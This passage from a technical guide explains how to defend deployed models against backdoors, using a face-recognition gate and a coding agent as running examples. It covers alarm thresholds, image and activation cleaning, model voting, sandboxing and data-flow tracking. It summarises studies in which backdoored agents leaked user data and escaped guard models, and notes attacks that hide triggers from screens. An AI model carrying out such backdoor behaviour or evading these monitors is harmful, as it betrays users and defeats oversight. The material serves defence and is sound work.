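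*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

where *p* is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, *m* is the miss rate and *a* is the false alarm rate. When *p* is this small, lowering the miss rate hardly helps. A screen that caught every trigger would still give about 1 real alarm in 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.01%, or 10 false alarms a day.

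The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the real cases are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Its example assumes 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both needs a false alarm rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although the best came close to the requirement.

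Ten triggered attempts a day is a high estimate for the gate. If an attacker tries only once a year, a false alarm rate of 0.01% produces about 3,650 false alarms for each real attempt. The screen may still be worth having, but because nobody knows the real number of attacks, it is better to set the threshold by the number of alarms staff can review than by the share of alarms that are real.

The gate can use different thresholds for different employees. Suppose employees with wide access rights make 1% of the attempts, and attackers only want to impersonate them. If the gate screens only the attempts that the model attributes to those employees, a 1% false alarm rate gives about 10 false alarms a day. Half the alarms are then real, even though the screen is no more accurate. However, the gate no longer screens attempts to impersonate ordinary employees.

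### Setting the threshold

The operator can work backwards from the staff available:

1. Fix the number of alarms that staff can review. Suppose the gate's guards can handle 20 a day.
2. Derive the allowed false alarm rate. Leaving room for 10 real alarms allows 10 false ones in 100,000 attempts, or 0.01%. Two screens running side by side have to share this allowance.
3. Calibrate the threshold on recent clean traffic from the live system.
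4. Estimate the miss rate at that threshold with planted triggers.
5. Recalibrate when the traffic changes.

*IDEA* (2026), a screen for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sets its threshold by ranking clean scores. With *n* scores, where higher means more suspicious, and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. For a target of 0.01%, 99,999 clean scores put the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With fewer than 9,999 scores, the position is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and the screen never raises an alarm.

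This rule keeps the false alarm rate at or below the target on average, but the rate from any one calibration set can be higher. With 9,999 scores, there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.03%. With 99,999 scores, there is a 5% chance that it exceeds about 0.016%. *RPP* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned samples, gives an upper bound of α + 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* clean samples, so 1,000 clean samples cannot guarantee a rate below about 0.1%.

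*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calibrates its screen on 20 to 100 clean examples and uses the common 5% false alarm rate. At a gate used by 100,000 legitimate people a day, that rate would stop 5,000 of them. Fitting a curve to a small sample, as Gao and colleagues did for STRIP, does not make a much lower rate practical. At 0.01%, the threshold would be negative in all five of their main tests, and STRIP would flag nothing because entropy cannot fall below zero.

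The owner should measure the false alarm rate on clean inputs not used for calibration. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, explains the rule of 3, which states that if *N* independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is at most 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% therefore takes at least 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. A screen whose true rate was exactly 0.01% would pass this test only 5% of the time.

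By the rule of 30, a test with 30 errors estimates the error rate to within 30% of its true value, with 90% confidence. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, 30 errors would take about 300,000 clean inputs, or three days of traffic at the gate. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, add that 11 errors are enough for an estimate within 50%, which would take just over a day.

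They also warn that both rules are too optimistic when the same people appear repeatedly. Ten samples from each of a hundred people provide less certainty than one sample from each of a thousand. One employee with unusual glasses might set off the alarm at the gate every morning. The owner should include as many people as possible, count how many different people set off alarms, and keep each person's photographs in either the calibration set or the test set, but not both. *IDEA* separates its data by application for the same reason.

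Recent traffic may also contain triggers. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 attempts in the calibration sample are triggered and have the highest scores. A threshold set at the tenth-highest score then falls in the middle of them, and the screen will miss about half of similar attempts. A guard can prevent this by checking the 50 or so highest-scoring photographs against the employees' badges before the owner sets the threshold.

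To measure the miss rate, the owner can plant a known backdoor in a separate copy of the model and photograph volunteers wearing the trigger in front of the gate's camera. If the screen catches all of 300 independent triggered photographs, the rule of 3 gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is 1% or less. This result applies only to that trigger, so the owner should test several kinds, including source-specific ones. The test must also use the final threshold, because a threshold strict enough for 0.01% false alarms may miss triggers that the screen caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

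An alarm threshold may stop working well when conditions change. Security Magazine notes that some biometric technologies make more errors in winter, so a threshold calibrated in July may not suit January. The FBI tracked the live performance of its fingerprint system for five years to determine the threshold for automatic decisions, according to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010). Changes in how engineers train a model can also make a threshold unsuitable. Khilar found that a threshold for scanning models wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the scores fixed the problem.

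If the gate normally has 10 false alarms a day, a day with 20 or more should happen by chance only about once a year. Staff should find the cause of such a spike before recalibrating, because an attacker could send odd but harmless inputs to get the owner to raise the threshold.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Entry gate | Coding agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Keep the gate closed | Skip the document or stop the task | Honest users suffer from every false alarm |
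| Second capture | Take another photograph | Little use, since the same file contains the same text | The attacker gets another try |
| Send to a person | A guard checks the face | A developer reviews the planned action | Staff time and attention |
| Simpler system | Badge and PIN | Fixed scripts with no model | The attacker may prefer the simpler system |
| Clean and continue | Repair the image and classify it again | Delete the suspicious passage | Cleaning can damage normal inputs |

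Taking a second photograph of anyone who is flagged can remove many false alarms with little extra effort. At a 1% false alarm rate, about 1,000 honest people a day would need a second photograph. If the two results were independent, the screen would flag only 10 of them twice, which meets the 0.01% target. In practice, more would probably be flagged twice, because the same face in the same light often gets a similar score. Asking people to take off their glasses and hats makes the second photograph differ more from the first and removes many physical triggers.

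The gate should also keep the result from the first photograph. If the model recognises someone as the chief executive with glasses and as a contractor without them, a guard should investigate even if the second photograph passes the screen. If passing either screening is enough, an attacker who can keep the trigger on gets a second try, which raises a 1% miss rate to about 2%.

If guards spend 30 seconds on each alarm, 1,000 alarms take more than eight hours and 20 take ten minutes. Guards should identify the person rather than look for a trigger in the photograph, because the trigger may be an ordinary pair of glasses. They can compare the face with the chief executive's badge without recognising the trigger.

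Operators can also base their response on the pattern of alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. At the gate, operators could take another photograph after a first alarm and call a guard if the same person triggers a second alarm within a week.

Any simpler system that handles flagged inputs must be at least as hard to fool as the model. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen badge and PIN could set off the alarm on purpose to avoid the face check.

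### Cleaning images with Februus

The gate can make a person wait, but a car approaching a stop sign needs an answer at once. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, designed a defence for such systems. It cleans every image, so it needs no alarm:

1. Run the classifier and use Grad-CAM to map the regions that most influenced the label.
2. Cover the most influential regions with a neutral colour. The owner chooses the cut-off once, in advance, by finding the largest removal that keeps the loss of clean accuracy acceptable. Doan and colleagues allowed less than two percentage points.
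3. Fill the gap with a generative network trained on unlabelled clean images. During its training, one critic network judges whether the whole image looks real and another judges the filled area.
4. Classify the restored image with the original model.

Februus removes a possible trigger from an image and then fills the gap, because leaving it unfilled can lower accuracy by as much as 10%. This lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25% on four datasets, including one of faces from 170 people. It took 6 to 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, and faces took the longest.

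Doan and colleagues describe the effect on clean images as small, but accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points for faces and 1.65 points for German traffic signs. At the gate, the smaller loss would mean about 70 more errors a day. The larger would mean 1,650, which is more than the number of false alarms from a screen with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cleaning only flagged images would limit this damage, but the defence would then depend on the screen's miss rate.

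Cleaning reduced the success rate of a source-specific backdoor from 98.0% to 15.2%. Stronger cleaning could reduce it further, but would also lower accuracy. With a trigger large enough to cover a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 80.6% because the network had to generate so much of the image.

An attacker who controls training can try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM. In Doan and colleagues' tests, strongly hiding the trigger lowered the attack success rate and clean accuracy. It also reduced the model's average confidence to below 20%, which an owner could notice.

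Februus's face experiments used a tattoo and small flags on clothing as triggers, so it is unclear how well the method handles glasses. The generator would have to fill in the area around the eyes, and the classifier would then identify a partly generated face. An access control system should therefore not open a restricted door based on a restored photograph alone.

### Correcting the model's internal values with FIRE

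*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's activations instead of the image. FIRE is meant for inputs that another screen has already flagged but that the system must still answer. It relies on the observation that a trigger tends to shift the activations in roughly the same direction for every image, so subtracting that shift should restore the correct label.

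Before deployment, the owner averages the activations of about 100 clean images at several layers. For each flagged image, FIRE then does the following:

1. Make a copy with blurring and altered colours, which tends to weaken the trigger more than the real content.
2. Starting at the earliest layer, update the average activations of all flagged images so far and of their altered copies.
3. Estimate the trigger's direction as *b* = ½(flagged average − clean average) + ½(flagged average − altered average).
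4. Subtract *b* from the image's activations and run the remaining layers.
5. Return the new label if it differs from the original one. Otherwise repeat the process at the next layer, and keep the original label if no layer changes it.

Suppose one activation averages 2 for clean images, 8 for flagged images and 4 for their altered copies. Then *b* is ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, and FIRE lowers a flagged image's value from 9 to 4.

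Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE on 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. By the tenth flagged image, the model labelled 42% to 89% of triggered images correctly with FIRE. ZIP, which cleans images with a diffusion model, was less accurate in all 21 cases. FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, while ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds.

FIRE is much weaker at the start. On one CIFAR-10 network, its average accuracy across seven attacks was 22% on the first flagged image and 73% on the tenth. A wrong label is not necessarily the one the attacker wanted, but this is still poor for a gate that the attacker needs to get past only once. ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks the image and pads its edges, averaged 59% from the first image and took about 3 milliseconds. Using ShrinkPad to make FIRE's altered copies matched ShrinkPad's accuracy on the first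 image and improved accuracy on later images for six of the seven attacks.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Accuracy on the tenth image fell by only 1.2 percentage points when 10% of the flagged images were clean and by 4.3 points when 20% were. But with a 1% false alarm rate at the gate, about 99% of flagged images would be clean. Keeping that share to 20% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.0025%. FIRE also returns the first label that differs from the original, so any change to a correctly classified clean image's label is an error.

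### Tired reviewers, full queues and revealing responses

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms intrusion-detection staff tolerate, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggest that most operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Guards may so stop checking alarms carefully even at the gate's 0.01% target. Managers can add test alarms to the queue and record how many the guards catch. With 10 false alarms and one test a day, guards should catch about 1 alarm in 11, even in a year without an attack.

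An attacker can also fill the queue on purpose, for example by posting hundreds of bug reports that set off the coding agent's screen and hiding the real trigger among them. If the system lets inputs through when the queue is full, the trigger reaches the agent, and if it rejects them, the agent can't do its work. The operator can limit both risks by capping the number of alarms from each source (with one shared cap for all new accounts), suspending sources that exceed the cap, and reviewing the potentially most harmful inputs first.

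The response may also reveal what the screen detected. An attacker who sees a message such as "unusual glasses" learns what to change. The gate should display the same request to see a guard whether the screen raised an alarm or the photograph was blurred. The reason should go in a log that only investigators can read. If only flagged images go through ZIP, a delay of more than a second also reveals the alarm. Silent cleaning with Februus or FIRE reveals less, but an attacker at the gate will always know whether it opened.

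## Limiting the harm a triggered model can do

Every screen misses some triggers, so the operator has to plan for the model producing the output the attacker wants. That output does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. The operator can check it against other models or sensors, block certain actions with fixed rules, and limit the model's permissions so that a bad output can do little damage. These defences are weakest when the harmful output is of a kind the model produces in normal use.

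### Votes among models

The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* recommends running each input through several models from different sources and accepting only a unanimous or majority answer. Unlike an adversarial example, which often works on several models, a backdoor works only on models that someone has tampered with. Even if two suppliers delivered backdoored models, they would probably have chosen different triggers.

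Suppose the entry gate uses three face-recognition models, and each has a 1% chance of containing the attacker's backdoor. If these chances are independent, the attacker controls a majority with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. But if all three models learn from the same photographs, and there is a 0.5% chance that someone has poisoned those photographs, the attacker is about 17 times as likely to control a majority. The gate's owner could easily create this shared risk by buying three different networks and fine-tuning them all on photographs that the same employee labelled.

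Splitting the training data reduces this risk. Deep Partition Aggregation, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), trains each model on a separate part of the data and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leading label to the runner-up shortens the lead by two, so *n* poisoned examples cannot overturn a lead of more than 2*n* votes. Withstanding 50 poisoned photographs would therefore take more than 100 models, each trained on less than 1% of the data. The gate's owner could instead train three models, each on photographs from a different labeller, so a dishonest labeller would control only one vote.

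Language models from different suppliers may share a base model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90% on one benchmark and at 100% on another. Two products built on the same backdoored open-weight model could therefore respond to the same trigger.

Models with no known connection also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74–0.82, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. These were ordinary errors, so they don't show how often models share a backdoor. But *When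 LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists shared pretraining biases as a possible cause, and poisoned web pages could likewise end up in several suppliers' pretraining data.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes a limit on the accuracy of any vote among models. If β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. β was 5.2% on a mathematics benchmark and zero on 130 questions from a science benchmark. An operator can measure β on ordinary inputs but not on triggered ones, because the trigger is unknown.

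Requiring all three of the gate's models to accept a person makes an attack harder but turns away more honest people. If each model wrongly rejects 0.1% of employees, the gate could wrongly reject up to 0.3%, or 300 people a day.

### Agreement between sensors and video frames

Many driverless vehicles combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A fusion model processes both signals together. It can be attacked through one sensor, although engineers often regard fusion as a defence because each sensor can confirm the other. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack through the camera alone, and *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes one that uses a few dozen false LiDAR points. Neither attack needs a backdoor. *BadFusion* (2024) presents a fusion-model backdoor whose trigger only the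 camera has to pick up.

Because a fusion model is a single model, poisoned training can teach it to follow one sensor and ignore the other. A separate depth model at the gate avoids this problem if ordinary code compares the two models' outputs and keeps the gate closed when they identify different people.

With video, a system can also compare successive frames, but a backdoor trained on many views of its trigger may not produce the flicker that Evtimov and colleagues saw with physical adversarial objects.

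*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested physical triggers on a backdoored object detector, using 100 consecutive video frames at each of several angles and distances. Fixed patterns worked in only 27–52% of frames on average. A chessboard pattern worked in 93% of frames at the best angle, about 15% at the worst, and none at the greatest distance. When the backdoor was trained on varied images of a basketball and triggered with a real one, the success rate averaged about 75% and never fell below 40%.

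Other attacks have worked even more consistently. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the spatial relationship between objects as a trigger and reports success rates above 95% on nine videos totaling 17,100 frames. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found that all but one of its physical triggers reached a success rate of at least 98% on face-recognition models once the attacker had poisoned enough of the data. An earring worked less often as it moved off the face, but glasses do not have this problem.

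Suppose the gate requires the same identity in ten frames. At the best distance in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the chessboard worked in 83% of frames and the real basketball in 98%. If frames were independent, the chessboard would pass all ten about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰) and the basketball 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Successive frames usually resemble each other, so the true figures are probably higher, and an attacker could raise them further by practising where to stand. If the model recognises an honest employee in 99.5% of frames, about 5% of employees would fail the ten-frame test and have to try again.

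### Fixed rules and simple controllers

A trigger cannot change a rule that does not use the model's output, such as a PIN check. Suppose a system requires both a face match and a PIN. If the trigger fools the face model 90% of the time and the attacker has a 2% chance of knowing the chief executive's PIN, the attacker can pass both checks as the chief executive 1.8% of the time. This protection requires that the PIN check run in separate software and that the face model be unable to waive it.

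The gate can also apply fixed rules after the model has recognised a face. For example, it could refuse to admit the chief executive twice without an exit in between, using a log that the face model cannot edit. These rules are easy to test because they are short programs with few possible inputs.

Engineers use a similar idea, called the Simplex architecture, for machines that move. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it does not need the learned controller's abilities.

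Consider a delivery vehicle that moves at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and takes *t* seconds to react. It needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 12 metres. The monitor would let the learned controller steer until an obstacle was almost 12 metres away, then hand over to a controller that brakes.

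A monitor that can brake protects against a backdoor in the steering but not necessarily one in the perception. Zhang and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a detector miss most objects, and a monitor that relied on this detector would not brake for them. The monitor therefore needs its own measurement of distance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component leaves the system open to shared faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces them.

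The obvious safe state for the gate is to stay closed to anyone trying to enter. No simple substitute for the coding agent can write programs, so the agent's fixed rules have to block particular actions.

### What guards caught on backdoored agents

Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to send a user's data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, one for customer service with software tools and one for browsing websites. In the customer-service tests, with 100 poisoned examples in a training set of about 4,000, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

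Four existing guard models screened the training data for poisoned examples that the attacker had supplied directly, and none found more than 8% of them. When the poisoned examples came from instructions hidden in web pages, one guard found 69% of them with no false alarms. But it missed 372, and 225 had been enough to begin planting a backdoor in the web agent.

Two guard models monitored the agents at run time. With either guard, the attack success rate on customer-service tasks stayed at 100%. On web tasks, one guard lowered it from 92% to 85%, and the other did not lower it. A separate monitor, based on changes in the model's weights, flagged every triggered task but also 97–100% of clean ones.

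Boisvert and colleagues attribute the guards' failures to judging each input or action by itself. Sending a customer's address to another server, for example, may be theft or a legitimate part of the task. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes ReAgent, which uses more context. It compares the agent's actions with its written reasoning, then has the agent reconstruct the user's instruction from that reasoning and compares the result with the real instruction. The first comparison should catch a backdoor that changes only the actions, and the second should catch one that also changes the reasoning. However, the suspect model performs part of the check, and the check may miss a flaw in code the user asked for, since writing that code is consistent with the instruction.

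Token probabilities also appear to be a poor signal for agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that defences for standalone language models do not carry over directly, because planning, memory and tool results can obscure the statistical traces those defences rely on. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes defences designed for backdoored agents as comparatively scarce. For now, the coding agent's owner should rely more on permissions than on these guards.

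### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many different tasks, that an agent typically has access to every tool whatever the task, and that the user may know nothing about security. The coding agent's owner can make this easier by defining a few types of task, such as fixing a bug or updating documentation, and setting permissions for each.

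| Control | Possible setting for the coding agent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A fixed list for each type of task; no automatic installation of plugins | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Files | Write access to one copy of the repository; no access to passwords or keys | Harmful changes to that copy |
| Network | Connections only to named servers | Leaks through a permitted server |
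| Approval | A developer approves merging, deployment and permanent deletion | Approval without proper review |

A sandbox enforces the limits on files and network connections through the operating system, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why both limits are necessary. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out secret login keys. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

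The owner also has to check what the sandbox covers. In Anthropic's coding agent, one sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in file tools. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes this gap. Even then, the agent can use a permitted connection to leak any data it can read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and hides confidential data in a plausible message. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker without network access could still use a backdoor to delete data or change permissions.

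Human approval works best when requests are rare. Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The owner can let the agent edit and test code freely inside the sandbox and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The approval screen should show the exact command or code change, because a triggered model could write a misleading summary.

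Most measurements of tool permissions concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) tested a tool filter in which a language model chooses the smallest set of tools before the agent starts. Attacks succeeded 3–15% of the time, depending on the type of task.

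A backdoored model should not choose which tools it can use, because a trigger in the user's request could make it choose too many. A fixed list of tools set by the owner avoids this, but it cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools on the list.

### Tracking untrusted data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts how an agent may use data from untrusted sources. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

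1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a second model extracts it. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, rules written in ordinary code check these labels and allow or block the call.

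Suppose the coding agent has to fix a bug described in a public report that contains a trigger. The second model reads the report and might return a false file name, but it cannot run commands. The interpreter labels the file name as untrusted, and a rule can stop the agent from using it in a command.

The protection is weaker if the trigger reaches the planning model, for instance through a date or a phrase in the user's request. In CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, text that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. A triggered planner could therefore write the attacker's address into the program and satisfy a rule that requires a trusted address. A rule about who may read the company's code would still block the transfer, as would a fixed list of permitted addresses.

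Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a stronger guarantee for their system. Even a fully compromised planner gains no authority beyond what the trusted tools allow, provided the developer has labelled the data correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. The guarantee does not fully cover plans that use endorsement, an explicit step that marks untrusted data as trusted.

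Strict tracking blocks many legitimate tasks. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on banking tasks, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs. Without its rules, it completed about twice as many and let some attacks through. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar loss for an agent that plans before it reads untrusted data. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured two defences that limit tools without tracking data:

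| Source | Defence | Attack-free tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | Tool filter | 69.7% | 6.5% |
| Same | List of permitted tools (estimated from recorded runs) | 60.1% | 9.6% |
| *SPA* | Planning first, without data tracking | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Same | Planning first, with data tracking | 29.0% | 0.0% |
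| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with its rules on | 37.5% | 0% |

The models and tasks differ between sources, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. All the attacks were prompt injections, and a backdoored planner could do more harm.

Better rules can recover some of the lost usefulness. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the rules of FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, and 62.5% under rules based on where data came from. Garby and colleagues' agent, which uses endorsement, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Tracking also increases token use. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task.

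CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before deployment. It checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. In a simulated security team's workflow, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This difference was expected because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. Their approval rule checks only that the plan requests approval, so the deployment tool must still wait for a person to grant it.

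### Checking generated code

Permissions limit what the coding agent does during a task, but the code it writes may later run with much wider access. The usual first check on that code is static analysis, which looks for known kinds of flaw without running the program. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that static analysers detect only a small part of the insecurity in generated code, and that their warnings are barely better than chance at identifying insecure programs.

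Deliberate flaws can be equally hard to find. *Poison with Style* (2026) tested CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on code from a poisoned model. CodeShield detected none of the flaws in three categories, including cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. It detected 75% of the flaws in a fourth category, those that let an attacker run operating-system commands.

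Language models may be better than static analysers at reviewing code. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) tested three of each on ten C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities. The language models had F1 scores of 0.75–0.80, and the static analysers had 0.26–0.55. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. The vulnerabilities did not come from backdoored models, so the scores may not carry over to flaws that an attacker designed to escape review.

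*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that different scanners are good at finding different types of flaw, which is a reason to use more than one. It also found that a language model had reported a logging problem in code that did no logging. The coding agent's owner could combine two scanners with a reviewing model from another publisher, and have a developer read any change to login, payment or encryption code. The agent should not be able to approve its own changes or edit the tests its code must pass.

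### Harm within the model's authority

Permissions cannot stop a wrong answer that the model is authorised to give. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent involved a request to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Blocking all payments based on files would have stopped both attacks but made the task impossible.

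Both running examples have the same problem. The gate's model has to identify people, so a backdoor that makes it give the wrong name needs no extra permission. The coding agent has to write code, so a backdoor that makes it put a hidden flaw in a login function needs none either. An agent that reviews bug reports could also mark a serious vulnerability as harmless without using any forbidden tool.

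The owner can reduce such harm by giving the model less to decide. The company could keep the agent away from login code, or release its changes to a few internal users before customers get them. A payment agent could have a daily limit of £500 and a one-day delay before money leaves the account. An attacker could still take £500 a day until someone noticed, so the limit should reflect how much the company can afford to lose and how quickly it expects to discover the theft.

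## Monitoring, tracing and repairing after an attack

An operator's records largely determine how quickly it discovers an attack and how well it can repair the system afterwards. Before deployment, a defender has to search for an unknown trigger among all possible inputs. After deployment, the attacker usually has to send the trigger through the operator's system to use the backdoor, and a saved copy of that input makes the search much easier. Kaneko's method of reconstructing a trigger rule also needs such examples. Saved inputs help less when the trigger is something nobody sends, such as a date.

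### What to log

The owner needs enough information to rerun a suspicious decision exactly as it happened:

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| The input as the model received it, and its source | Reproducing the attack and recovering the trigger |
| Model version, hash of its files and type of processor | Rerunning the input under the same conditions |
| The label and probabilities, or the full answer | Seeing what the backdoor does |
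| Screen scores and the threshold in force | Finding earlier attempts that got through |
| Actions that followed, such as opening a gate or running a command | Assessing the damage |

Logs should contain the input itself, because investigators cannot recover a trigger from a hash of it. The coding agent's owner should also save the text of every web page the agent reads, since an attacker can change the page afterwards.

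Storing the entry gate's photographs costs little. At 100 kilobytes each, 100,000 photographs a day take up 10 gigabytes, or 900 gigabytes over 90 days. Privacy law restricts how long the company can keep them more than storage does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, and it lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it. It sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and justify it.

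The company could, for example, keep all photographs for 30 days and keep those that the model matched to employees with wide access rights for a year. But if it discovered two months after the attack that someone had impersonated an ordinary employee, it would have no picture of the trigger. It should encrypt the photographs and store them on a separate machine, where the gate can add records but not change them. The people who label photographs or train the model should not have access, since one of them may be the attacker.

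### Patterns across many requests

Ten triggered attempts are hard to notice in a daily total of 100,000. But if all ten impersonate a chief executive who normally enters four times a day, that executive's count more than triples. The gate's owner should therefore count entries per employee and compare them with exit records and travel bookings.

An attacker who gets in only once may not change the counts noticeably. To catch such an attack, the gate could send employees with wide access rights a message each time it admits someone under their name. A chief executive who got this message while abroad would know at once that something was wrong, whatever trigger the attacker used.

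Investigators can look for what the coding agent's unusual actions have in common. If the agent tried to contact an unknown server during three unrelated tasks and had read the same web page before each attempt, that page may well contain the trigger.

### Repairing a model with captured inputs

Veldanda, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, proposed using live inputs to repair an image classifier. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2021) revised the method in a later paper of the same name. It works as follows:

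1. Before deployment, retrain a copy of the model on clean images and on noisy versions of them, in which random values replace 10–60% of the pixels. Choose the highest learning rate, and then the highest noise level, that costs no more than about three percentage points of clean accuracy. This weakens the backdoor without assuming anything about the trigger.
2. Run the original model and the treated copy side by side. When they disagree, quarantine the input and use the treated copy's answer. (The 2020 version gave no answer.)
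3. After collecting 200 quarantined images, use them and 500 clean images to train a CycleGAN, a generative system that learns to turn one kind of image into another. In this case, it learns to add the trigger to clean images.
4. Retrain both models on these artificial triggered images with their correct labels.
5. Return both models to service, and repeat the process if new triggers appear.

Training the CycleGAN took about five hours on one desktop graphics card, and the models could stay in service meanwhile. The 2021 tests covered several kinds of trigger:

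| Trigger and images | Attack success rate: original → treated → repaired | Clean accuracy: original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, 1,283 faces | 100% → 35.2% → 0% | 97.9% → 92.0% |
| Lipstick, 1,283 faces | 91.5% → 32.3% → 0% | 97.2% → 93.2% |
| Sticky note, traffic signs | 99.8% → 13.4% → 0% | 95.5% → 93.0% |
| Photo filter, traffic signs | 90.1% → 3.3% → 3.2% | 95.1% → 92.3% |
| Two shapes together, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 4.4% → 2.3% | 87.7% → 84.1% |
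| Red square, ImageNet | 100% → 43.5% → 0% | 71.9% → 68.3% |

The method also worked when an attacker held back one of a model's three triggers. The first repair removed the two that the attacker had used and left the third with a success rate of 6.7%. A second round removed it. Repair was less effective with about two clean images per person instead of nine. The sunglasses trigger still succeeded 33.7% of the time afterward, and accuracy fell to 85.6%.

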